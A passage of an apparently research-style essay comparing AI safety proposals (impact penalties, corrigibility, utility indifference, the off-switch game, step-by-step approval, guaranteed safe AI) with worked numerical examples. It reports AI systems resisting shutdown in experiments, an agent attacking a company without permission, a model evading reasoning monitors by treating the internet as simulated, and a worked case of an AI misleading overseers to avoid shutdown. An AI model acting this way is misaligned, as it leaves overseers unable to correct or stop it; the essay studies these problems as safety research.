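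A more accurate forecasting model makes no difference if an agent never uses it to predict the consequences of its actions. According to Willison (2026), an agent called Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, until they pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. If prompted, today's language models could surely have predicted that a café without a stove would have trouble cooking eggs. Opus 4.7 likewise rarely checked whether it had permission to attack a real company. When researchers added clues that it had no permission, it attacked much less often.

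Procedures can make an agent check details such as prices and delivery times, as they did with Claudius, but they only cover questions that somebody has thought of. Claudius and its manager were ready to agree in advance with an employee on a price for January's onions, until another employee told them that a US law from 1958 bans such contracts. Checking prices and delivery times would not have revealed the problem.

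A model could forecast people's reactions perfectly and still do harm if it believed the people weren't real. To avoid that mistake, it would have to weigh the evidence about where it was more fairly, or treat its surroundings as real whenever it was unsure. Developers can also cut the agent's connection to the outside world, which Anthropic believes would have prevented the four incidents.

Checking the agent's reasoning is less dependable. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run for signs of reckless behaviour. They would have caught the other main incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because they accepted the model's reasoning that the internet was simulated.

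It may be easier to restrict an agent's later conduct than to predict it. If the checkout software rejects any price below cost, the shop's owner no longer has to predict whether Claudius will resist the next customer who asks for a discount.

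## An AI told to have little impact

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose judging an action's impact by what someone could have predicted beforehand. In an example like one of theirs, an AI makes breakfast on election day for a capricious voter. He gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice partly for that reason, and so breaks what would have been a tie between Alice and Bob. The breakfast decided the election, but they don't think it should count as a large impact, because in such a close race any number of trivial events could have done the same. If Alice had a 50% chance of winning whichever breakfast the voter ate, the breakfast had no impact by their measure.

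Unlike a rule such as "never sell below cost", the restriction that Armstrong and Levinstein wanted would also cover harms nobody had listed. Their AI maximises

U = u − μR

where u measures how well it does its task, R is a penalty for changing the world, and μ sets how much the penalty counts. There is an upper limit on u but none on R, so success at the task can't make up for an enormous change.

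To define R, they compare the world in which the AI starts up (X) with the world in which it never does (¬X). In their set-up, the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The gas works like a coin toss, so P(Y | X) is also an intervention probability. The AI describes each possible world by coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. Armstrong and Levinstein want millions or billions of these, so that no AI could gain great power without disturbing some of them. If V is a complete set of values for all the variables, then

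R = max over all V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

Taken literally, this formula can miss large changes, because with so many variables every complete combination of values is extremely unlikely. If an AI moved each of 1,000 independent yes-or-no variables from 50% to 60%, R would still be less than 10⁻²²⁰. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions could also work. A simple alternative is to add up the changes in the separate probabilities, which here gives 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. The calculations below use this summed penalty.

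### Counting the options an action removes

Later researchers measured what the agent could still do after an action, which avoids having to choose billions of variables. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, penalise an agent for making other states of the world harder to reach. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

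reach(x, y) = max over all plans of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps from x to y and γ is a number slightly below 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. Relative reachability compares the current state s with a baseline state s′:

penalty = (1/|S|) Σ max(reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0)

The sum covers all |S| possible states y. An agent that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole, and if it breaks a hundred vases it loses access to many more states.

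Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer gives the agent some extra goals, which can be random. Qᵢ(a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for goal i after taking action a, and ∅ stands for doing nothing:

penalty = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(∅)

The agent maximises its task reward minus λ times this penalty. Suppose it could earn rewards of 10, 8 and 2 on three goals if it did nothing, and 10, 5 and 4 if it took the action. The penalty is then (0 + 3 + 2)/20 = 0.25. Gains count as well as losses because an agent that prevents its own shutdown becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would ignore this.

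Both measures need a baseline, and a bad one can make the agent behave strangely. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has an incentive to stop other people from changing anything. In Krakovna and colleagues' simulated sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, it has an incentive to undo its own work. After earning a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt, an agent put the vase back, and it fell and broke.

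The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both problems by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. To catch delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks several steps later, the agent also has to simulate the future with and without that action.

| Measure | What the AI has to predict |
|---|---|
| Armstrong and Levinstein's R | The probabilities of millions or billions of variables, with the AI on and with it off |
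| Relative reachability | The states that follow from acting and from doing nothing, and how quickly the agent could get from each of them to every other state |
| Attainable utility preservation | The most reward the agent could collect for each extra goal, after acting and after doing nothing |

The last two measures concern the agent's own abilities. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, call such measures indexical. The agent would receive almost no penalty for a rumour that frightened a thousand employees if the agent could still do everything it could do before. Each Qᵢ is also a forecast of how the world would respond to a plan that the agent isn't going to carry out, so nobody can check the forecast against what happens.

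### From grid worlds to language models

Turner and colleagues tested their measure in five small grid worlds, each with one side effect to avoid, such as pushing a crate into a corner or disabling an off-switch. An agent using the measure with a perfect model of each world avoided all five. An agent using relative reachability with an older baseline avoided three, and an agent with no penalty avoided two.

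A version that learned by trial and error, without a model, disabled the off-switch because it compared acting and waiting only one step ahead. After waiting one step, it could still disable the switch, so disabling it immediately seemed to change very little. If staying on were the only extra goal, the Q values for disabling the switch and waiting would differ by 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give a difference of 250.

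In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved on to SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. In the task with random elements, their penalized agent disturbed the surrounding patterns 39% as much as an agent with no penalty and earned 11% more reward. In the other three tasks, it disturbed them about 28%, 63% and 75% as much. When they raised the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

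These worlds contain no people who interpret what the agent does. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) describes impact measures as hard to apply outside simple environments because they require the agent to observe the state of the world. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied the side effects of language-model agents by evaluating finished systems.

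Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted attainable utility preservation to such agents by replacing the forecast values Qᵢ with scores from overseers. These are smaller language models that each rate one aspect of an action, such as its honesty or fairness. The penalty adds up how far each score lies from the same overseer's score for a safe baseline action. After every step, the system adjusts the penalty's weight:

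new λ = old λ + 0.1 × (violation − target)

With a target of 10%, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01, so λ holds steady when one step in ten contains a violation. In a text adventure game full of moral choices, the rate of avoidable ethical violations was 21.5% without the penalty and 10.9% with it, and the average reward fell from 54 to 49. Another language model counted the violations.

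This method needs less foresight than the earlier ones, because observed violations make up for poor scores. But it can learn only from harm that has already happened and that somebody has noticed. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that did one another favours, some of which could harm a team that wasn't present. With a penalty for harming the absent team, the share of risky favours that did harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. The penalty targeted a harm that the researchers had specified in advance, so the result is only weak evidence of how well a general impact measure would work.

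### When ignorance looks like safety

If an AI can't foresee an effect of its action, it gives that effect the same probability whether or not it acts, and so records no impact. Armstrong and Levinstein see this as partly an advantage, because it helps to separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones. An AI can't deliberately use an effect that it doesn't foresee. If it uses the same model for its plans and its penalty, it can't plan to take over a power station without predicting that the takeover might succeed, and that prediction would raise R.

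I think this works for deliberate harm and for bad luck, but not for carelessness.

Suppose an AI buys supplies for a hospital and moves all the orders to the cheapest supplier. It predicts that the town's other supplier has a 5% chance of closing within a year whether or not the orders move, so it records no impact, just as it would for an event it couldn't affect. An experienced buyer would know that this supplier depends on the hospital, and would put the chance at 60% if the orders move and 5% if they don't. With the buyer's forecast, the penalty would be 0.55. A court might call the AI's choice negligent, since the usual standard is what a reasonably careful person would have foreseen.

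A better model would fix the supplier case, but it would also change the breakfast case. If an AI could tell that apricots would elect Alice and biscuits would elect Bob, the breakfast would get the largest penalty possible for a single variable. That seems right, because the AI would in effect be choosing the winner. But a very good forecaster might find such large effects in almost everything it did. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that in chaotic settings the penalty pushes an agent towards doing nothing, and pushes harder the better the agent predicts. Coarse variables don't fully solve this, since a small action can eventually change something as coarse as the weather.

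In another version of the penalty, Armstrong and Levinstein have the AI estimate what an ideal forecaster would predict:

R = E′[|P(Y | X) − P(Y | ¬X)|]

Here P stands for the ideal forecaster's probabilities and E′ for the AI's expectation about them. This version penalises the AI for ignorance it is aware of. If the AI thinks apricots are equally likely to raise or lower Alice's chances by 40 percentage points, its own forecast shows no effect, but the expected size of the effect is 0.4. An AI that suspected it didn't understand the hospital's suppliers would also record an impact. The drawback is that this version again penalises the breakfast, which the original proposal was meant to excuse.

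Ignorance is also more dangerous when the AI searches for low-penalty actions, because it will tend to find those whose impact its model underestimates, like the safest-looking of the twenty drafts. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) uses a version of attainable utility preservation based on the agent's beliefs, and proves a limit on the probability of safety violations when the agent has learned each of its values with a mean squared error of ε. Someone has to know ε to use this limit, and ε is hard to measure for effects that neither the AI nor its testers foresee.

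### When noise looks like impact

Forecast errors can also make a harmless action look harmful. Suppose an AI estimates probabilities by simulating 10,000 futures with an action and 10,000 without it, and tracks a yes-or-no variable that has a 50% probability either way. The two counts will still differ by chance. The difference between the two estimated probabilities has an SD of

√(2 × 0.25 / 10,000) = 0.0071

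and an average size of about 0.0056. The penalty ignores whether a difference is positive or negative, so these errors add up instead of cancelling out. Over 1,000 unaffected variables, they add about 5.6 to the penalty. A real shift of 0.05 in 20 other variables adds only 1.0.

Doing nothing carries no such penalty, because the AI compares it with itself and gets a difference of exactly zero. Suppose a harmless action is worth 10 to the AI, and a harmful one, which shifts those 20 variables, is worth 12. With perfect forecasts, their penalties are 0 and 1, so the AI picks the harmless action whenever μ is above 2. With noisy forecasts, the penalties are about 5.75 and 6.64. The AI then prefers the harmless action to the harmful one only if μ is above about 2.3, but it prefers doing nothing to the harmless action whenever μ is above about 1.7, so no value of μ makes it choose the harmless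 action.

Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, measured this kind of noise in the game they designed. Their side-effect score compares 1,000 states sampled with the agent's actions to 1,000 sampled without them. Random patterns typically scored about 0.1 even if the agent had never touched them. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of samples, so the AI in the example would need a million futures per option to reduce 5.6 to 0.56.

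The AI could instead estimate the noise by comparing two batches of futures in which it does nothing, then subtract it. If the 1,000 variables are independent, the total noise has a standard deviation of only about 0.13, so a real effect of 1.0 would be easy to detect. But social variables tend to move together. If, by chance, recessions are slightly more common in one batch, hundreds of variables shift at once, and the noise becomes much harder to subtract.

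Another remedy is to simulate both options with the same random numbers, called a shared seed, so that anything the action doesn't affect comes out the same in both futures. If an unaffected variable differs in only 0.5% of the pairs, the noise falls from 5.6 to about 0.56. This works well while both simulations use each random number for the same event. But if an email makes one employee miss a train, she meets different people, and the simulations soon use the same random numbers for different events. Once a variable differs in 25% of the pairs, the noise is back to about 4.0. At 50%, the two futures are no more alike than two unrelated ones, and the shared seed no longer helps.

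The extreme case is comparing one future with the action to one future without it. If the two have fully diverged, about 500 of the 1,000 unaffected variables will differ. Lindner and colleagues therefore favour comparing probabilities, as Armstrong and Levinstein did. As of 2021, Lindner's group knew of no impact penalty that did this in practice.

However, an agent can interfere without changing the probability of an outcome. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who may walk into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. If an agent always stopped this person but broke the vase itself 10% of the time, the probability of a broken vase would stay the same. Krakovna and colleagues would prefer to compare what the agent does with what would otherwise have happened on that occasion, which amounts to using the same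 random seed for both. They say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

### When people react to silence

An agent that does nothing in a grid world usually leaves it unchanged, but an agent's silence can affect people. Suppose the communications agent has sent an update every Monday for a year. Rumours spread in 12% of weeks with an update, but would spread in 40% of weeks without one, because employees would assume the worst. With silence as the baseline, the usual update gets a penalty of 0.28 for making rumours less likely, and silence gets none. A clumsy message that caused rumours 40% of the time would also get no penalty.

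Krakovna and colleagues gave a similar example in 2018. A self-driving car on a winding road would crash if it did nothing, so it gets no penalty for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway.

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline is a world in which the AI never starts, but if the start signal failed, people would probably just try again, and that world would soon contain the AI. People may also react to the AI having acted at all. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that others would report and discuss any action it took, which could influence economic policy or the development of AI. If the AI can foresee this, perhaps no useful action has a low impact. They suggest hiding the AI in a sealed box so that nobody can see whether it is running, but an agent that writes to a whole company can't be hidden this way.

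The stepwise baseline handles past reactions better. Once employees have changed their plans because of an announcement, those plans become part of the baseline, and the agent has no reason to reverse them. But it also has no reason to prevent harm that its own earlier actions have set in motion. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The stepwise baseline penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards.

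For the Monday updates, a better baseline would be the usual message. Lindner and colleagues discuss asking experts to design a safe default, but note that this takes time and isn't always feasible. Overman and Bayati's games had no option to do nothing, so their baseline was the available action with the fewest violations. Both solutions require a person or model to determine in advance what is safe, which is part of the work the impact measure was supposed to remove.

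### Is a rough penalty enough?

Naiff and Goel argue that an impact measure can be useful without being accurate everywhere. It has to be fairly accurate for low-impact actions, but for extreme ones it only has to be high enough that the AI avoids them. It can also err on the side of caution, though this makes the AI less useful. And people may agree about impact more easily than about values, since even enemies would agree that invading a country changes a great deal.

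Even a crude estimate would reveal an extreme action. An AI that planned to take over a country's power grid and banks might expect to shift 500 of the variables by 0.5 each, which would add 250 to the penalty, compared with 5.6 from noise. Armstrong and Levinstein stress that the penalty has to stop the AI before it makes sweeping changes, because an AI that controlled the world could set the variables to whatever values it liked.

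A roughly estimated penalty is much less effective against unlikely disasters. Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would reduce the probabilities of all 1,000 variables from 0.5 to zero. The action lowers each probability by only 0.0005, about a tenth of the average noise, so the estimated penalty hardly changes. Limiting each AI's impact also doesn't prevent many AIs from having a large impact together, as Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge. Naiff and Goel add that an AI could lower its penalty by changing its world model until it believed that its actions had little impact.

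Choosing μ is also risky. The obvious method is to start with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single reduction could take the AI from doing nothing to behaving dangerously. This would happen in the noisy example above, where no safe value exists.

Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent could also treat a high penalty as a signal to ask its designer for feedback. A rough measure is better suited to this use, because a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary question and doesn't have to stop the agent from acting. The designer might also know about the hospital's supplier, but the agent would ask only if its own forecast showed that something might be wrong.

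## An AI that must stay correctable, and a model that must approve its actions

Asking people for feedback helps only if they can then correct the AI or switch it off. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) require a corrigible AI to accept correction without resistance or manipulation, repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and build only AIs that are also corrigible. But almost any goal gives an AI a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't pursue the goal once it is off.

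### Making an AI indifferent to its off-switch

Suppose an AI runs a company's publicity campaign, and its programmers can press a shutdown button. The AI expects 100 points for the campaign if nobody presses the button, and 10 points for stopping safely if somebody does. With an honest progress report, the chance of a shutdown is 30%. A misleadingly cheerful report would cut this to 5%, at a cost of 5 points in lost work:

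Honest: 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73

Misleading: 0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 10 = 90.75

The AI therefore misleads its programmers. Raising the reward for stopping to 150 points wouldn't fix this, because the AI would then try to get itself shut down, perhaps by alarming people.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, suggested making the AI indifferent instead. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the AI receives compensation f when somebody presses the button. For each action a,

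f(a) = E[campaign reward | not pressed, a] − E[shutdown reward | pressed, a]

For the honest report, f is 100 − 10 = 90, so the AI's expected score is 100 points whether or not anyone presses the button. For the misleading report, f is 95 − 10 = 85, and the expected score is 95. The chance of a shutdown no longer affects the comparison, so the honest report scores higher by the 5 points the AI would lose by misleading people.

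Both expectations in the formula are the AI's own, so they don't have to be accurate. Even if the campaign would actually earn 20 points, or the programmers would have seen through the cheerful report, the AI still compares 100 with 95 and has no reason to mislead anyone. But the compensation has to change with the AI's current expectations. If the programmers fixed it at 90 and the AI later expected 300 points from the campaign, it would have a reason to resist again.

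Obeying a rule against manipulation takes much more foresight, because the AI has to predict what the programmers will believe after reading each possible report, and whether they would have decided differently with better information. Soares and colleagues also doubt that a penalty for manipulation would work, because an AI that still gained from changing its programmers' minds would look for ways to do so that the definition of manipulation didn't cover.

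Indifference removes the motive for manipulation, but it doesn't stop an AI from misleading people by accident. If a cheerful report took less time to write than an honest one, the AI would write the cheerful one, regardless of how that affected the programmers' judgement. An indifferent AI also won't sacrifice anything to stay correctable. Soares and colleagues describe an AI that writes software for heavy machinery and wouldn't accept the slightest inconvenience to make the machines stop when someone presses the button.

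In their other counterexample, an AI gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 points. It could also build a small arm that presses its own shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected reward given "not pressed" is 10, and the compensation for being shut down is set to match. The AI now expects 10 points either way, so it builds the arm, although the arm has no effect on the coin. This is the confusion between P(Y | a) and P(Y | do(a)) again, and Soares and colleagues think some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix it. Without a fix, an AI whose campaign was going badly might do something outrageous to get switched off.

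### Why an AI might wait for permission

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an AI that has an incentive to seek oversight. The AI tries to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow or reject it.

Suppose the AI thinks there is a 70% chance that an action is worth 10 to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the person blocks the action when it is bad.

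But people make mistakes. If the person misjudges the action with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 10e, so the AI should wait only if it thinks e is below 30%, which is its own chance of being wrong in this example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the child an off-switch.

The AI therefore needs a good model of how people choose and an accurate idea of its own reliability. Suppose it is 95% sure that the action is good, when only 70% is justified, and correctly expects the person to err 10% of the time. It values acting at 9 and waiting at 8.5, so it acts. At the justified 70%, acting is worth 4 and waiting is worth 6. Making the AI less sure of itself would help, but according to *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), an AI that is too uncertain asks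 so often that it is of little use.

Being uncertain about the wrong question doesn't make an AI any easier to correct. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might readily investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them.

The game also assumes that the person knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the deletion code is of the old or the new type. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

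| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person does best to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, which gives an average value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The AI therefore sometimes skips approval even though the person is perfectly rational and wants the same thing.

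Garber and colleagues show that the AI can always defer if it first tells the person which code it has. But they also show that giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange only a short message, sometimes makes the best AI defer less. An AI that knows far more than it can explain in a short message might often be in this position.

### Asking for less foresight

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes training AI agents not to care how long they run. Such an agent's preferences are incomplete, because it has preferences only between courses of events of the same length. It may prefer earning 40 points in two hours to earning 39 in two hours, but it has no preference between either of these and any result that takes one hour.

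Thornley proves that, with some further conditions, such an agent behaves roughly as if it couldn't affect when it will be shut down. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent will be shut down after one hour instead of two. It would earn 10 points in one hour or 40 in two, and it could give up 1 point to disable the shutdown button. An ordinary agent expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 25 points if it leaves the button alone and a certain 39 if it disables it, so it disables the button. Thornley's agent treats the 50% chance as fixed even if it disables the button, so it compares 25 with 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 39 = 24 and leaves the button alone. It doesn't have to predict what would make its overseers press the button, or how they would react to losing it.

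In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents in grid worlds to choose at random between shorter and longer games, and to pursue their goals well in whichever they chose. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that this can make agents forgo large gains. If pressing a button gives the agent three more moves to collect coins, an agent trained this way still chooses the short game about half the time, however many coins it misses. A communications agent of this kind wouldn't spend a minute renewing the software licence it needed to finish the week's work.

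Whether keeping an AI correctable is worth the drawbacks depends on how strongly AI systems would otherwise resist correction. Thorstad discusses an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

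Thorstad concludes that this is weak evidence that an AI would resist a clear request to stop when disaster threatened. Such a request is a sign that continuing may do harm, so an AI that cares about people's wishes should take it seriously. This argument is reasonable, but it requires the AI to understand people, which Thornley's proposal does not.

### Approval one step at a time

An overseer could also approve every step. In the off-switch game, the AI asks only if it expects the answer to be useful. Nayebi instead makes waiting a goal in itself. The AI has five goals, in strict order of priority: wait for approval, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. Their weights are so far apart that no success at the task can make up for acting without permission. Nayebi proves that in a single round, the best such AI always waits, even if the overseer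 is unreliable or knows less than the AI. In the file example, this would lower the average score from 1.75 points to 1.

The AI no longer has to predict whether the overseer will choose well, but the overseer has to predict what the action will do. Nayebi shows that a perfectly corrigible AI can still do more harm than good. The proof that people benefit assumes that the overseer refuses whenever stopping has the better expected result. To judge a company announcement, the overseer would need the forecast of employees' reactions that the AI lacked.

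Guarantees over many steps are much weaker. Nayebi's proof for that case requires each safety margin, which measures how far a safety goal outweighs the goals below it, to exceed 2Sγ/(1 − γ). Here S is the total of the weights and γ is the value the AI puts on a reward one step later, compared with the same reward now. The smallest margin is less than the fourth-largest weight, w, and S is more than 4w, so the condition implies

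w > 8wγ/(1 − γ)

This holds only if γ is below 1/9, which describes an AI that hardly plans ahead. Even then, the proven upper bound on the probability of a violation grows quickly with the number of steps. With γ = 0.1, it is 11 times as high for two steps as for one, and more than a billion times as high for ten steps. The real risk may be far lower, but the proof doesn't show this.

Nayebi also proves that no program can determine, for every AI and every environment, whether the AI will ever break the rules, because such a program could solve the halting problem. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, and Nayebi suggests horizons of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process), as in current safety tests. But the environment must be written as a program, so to check an agent that writes to employees, someone would first have to write a program that behaves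 like the employees.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to build the forecast of the world explicitly and make every action pass it. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of such designs with three parts:

- **A world model** gives a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
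- **A verifier** proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The world model has to cover all future effects that matter to the specification. Where feasible, it should over-approximate them by allowing for more than could really happen. For example, an engineer who doesn't know whether a bridge will carry 30 or 40 lorries can check that it holds 50.

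Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable. They suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours, without saying how likely each one is, and requiring the verifier to show that the AI is safe for every combination. This requires less prediction than an ordinary forecast. For example, a self-driving car's world model doesn't have to predict whether a pedestrian will step into the road if the car can stop in time either way.

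Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that the world isn't too chaotic to model, because the world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, an AI that is safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 99% over 10 steps and 37% over 1,000. They add that an AI able to carry out a complicated takeover would need to predict the world well, so if such an AI is possible, a good enough world model should be possible too.

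This reply doesn't cover careless harm. The AI that bought the hospital's supplies, for example, didn't need an accurate model of the town's economy to ruin the second supplier, but a verifier would need one to stop the order.

### Scientist AI and the social world

Yoshua Bengio, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, has proposed a system called Scientist AI. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, describes it as an AI that doesn't act but forms theories about the world from evidence. It could serve as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another AI's proposed action would do harm. Because the evidence rarely settles which theory is right, it averages over them:

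P(harm | do(a)) = Σ P(theory | evidence) × P(harm | do(a), theory)

Suppose that, given the evidence, one theory has a 90% probability of being true and another has a 10% probability. An action has a 1% chance of doing harm under the first theory and a 30% chance under the second. The estimated chance of harm is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 30% = 3.9%. A guardrail that blocked any action with an estimate above 2% would stop this one, but would allow it if the estimate came from the more probable theory alone.

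Worden argues that people usually think of world models as models of physical objects, although the unforeseen consequences of AI affect social life just as much. A guardrail for a chatbot would have to predict what users will think of the chatbot's answers, including users who wrongly believe it has feelings. The limits within which theories predict well are vaguer for theories of society than for theories in physics, and many theories of society imply that behaviour is unpredictable. Worden still sees some hope in using probabilities, if they are spread widely enough to reflect this ignorance. The guardrail would then veto more actions, including many harmless ones.

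Worden also wants world models built as conventional software, because nobody can prove general properties of a large neural network. That seems too strict for the social part of a world model. The language models that Vivalt tested had no such proofs, yet most were well calibrated. A record like that can justify some trust when new actions resemble those already tested, but much less when an AI has searched through thousands of actions for one that the guardrail will accept.

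### Approving a public statement

Suppose a company discovers that one of its phone chargers can give people a shock. Its AI drafts a public statement asking the 100,000 owners to stop using the charger and return it. The safety specification is that nobody gets hurt because of the company's decision, and the verifier has to approve the statement before it goes out.

If the world model allows every possible human reaction, the verifier rejects the statement, because an owner could open the charger to look for the fault and get a shock. It also rejects a gentler wording, because an owner could ignore it and keep using the charger, and it rejects saying nothing for the same reason. Since the verifier rejects every option, the company learns nothing about which is safest.

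If the world model allows only likely reactions, such as returning the charger, throwing it away or complaining online, the statement can pass. But the proof now covers only owners who react in one of those ways. Suppose each owner has a one-in-a-million chance of doing something else, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

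If the true chance is one in 100,000, the figure is 63%. The verifier's proof is valid in both cases, so the guarantee is only as reliable as the forecast of how owners will behave. It is also optimistic to assume that owners act independently, because one popular video showing how to open the charger could change thousands of reactions at once.

A more sensible specification would require the statement to cause fewer injuries than silence would. But verifying this would require knowing the statement's effect, which a list of possible reactions can't provide. Someone has to estimate, perhaps from earlier recalls, how many owners will open the charger after reading the statement and how many would have kept using it otherwise.

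### Which social tasks remain

Dalrymple and colleagues expect early successes with guarantees in narrow applications, such as machines that provably reject anyone without the right password, or DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens. They don't claim that guarantees are within reach for everything. They also suggest guaranteeing an AI's safety for a limited period, watching for signs that the world model is wrong, and switching to a simple backup system if any appear.

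Even a narrow application can depend on how people adapt to it. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them, and the cars' earlier good safety record may then no longer apply.

Safety is easiest to guarantee in social tasks where it depends on what the AI sends and not on how people react, because the verifier doesn't need a model of the reader. It could prove that a message contains no customer's address, goes only to people on an approved list and promises no refund above £50. It could also prove that an appointment system never books two patients for the same slot.

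Routine messages that researchers have tested many times, such as payment reminders, are an intermediate case. Past trials could support an upper limit on their probability of harm, as long as the wording and the readers stay similar. Researchers still can't set such a limit for messages meant to negotiate, calm a frightened public or persuade voters, because the whole purpose of these messages is to get a reaction.

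### How much each proposal has to predict

The table runs roughly from the proposals that need least foresight about people to those that need most.

| Proposal | Whose behaviour someone must predict | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Nobody's, to remove the motive for resisting | To the end of the task, but the AI's expectations can be wrong |
| Thornley's incomplete preferences | Nobody's, to leave the button alone | To the end of the task, for each possible length |
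| Off-switch game | The overseer's, when judging the proposed action | One decision |
| Rule against manipulation | The overseers', with and without the AI's influence | Until they decide whether to intervene |
| Approval of each step | That of everyone the step affects, but the overseer makes the forecast | Until any harm from the step would appear |
| Scientist AI | That of everyone the action affects, as probabilities | Until any harm would appear |
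| Guaranteed safe AI | That of everyone relevant to the specification, as a set that includes what they really do | For as long as the guarantee lasts |

Impact penalties belong near the bottom if they cover effects on people, because they also compare futures with and without an action. A single reaction missing from the set can invalidate a guarantee, whereas an ordinary forecaster can be wrong about a few people and still be useful.

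The proposals at the top need little foresight because they protect people only once somebody has decided to intervene. An indifferent AI would let the charger company switch it off an hour after a badly worded statement went out, but thousands of owners would have read the statement by then. Step-by-step approval could stop the statement in time if the overseer realised that some owners would try to work on the charger themselves.
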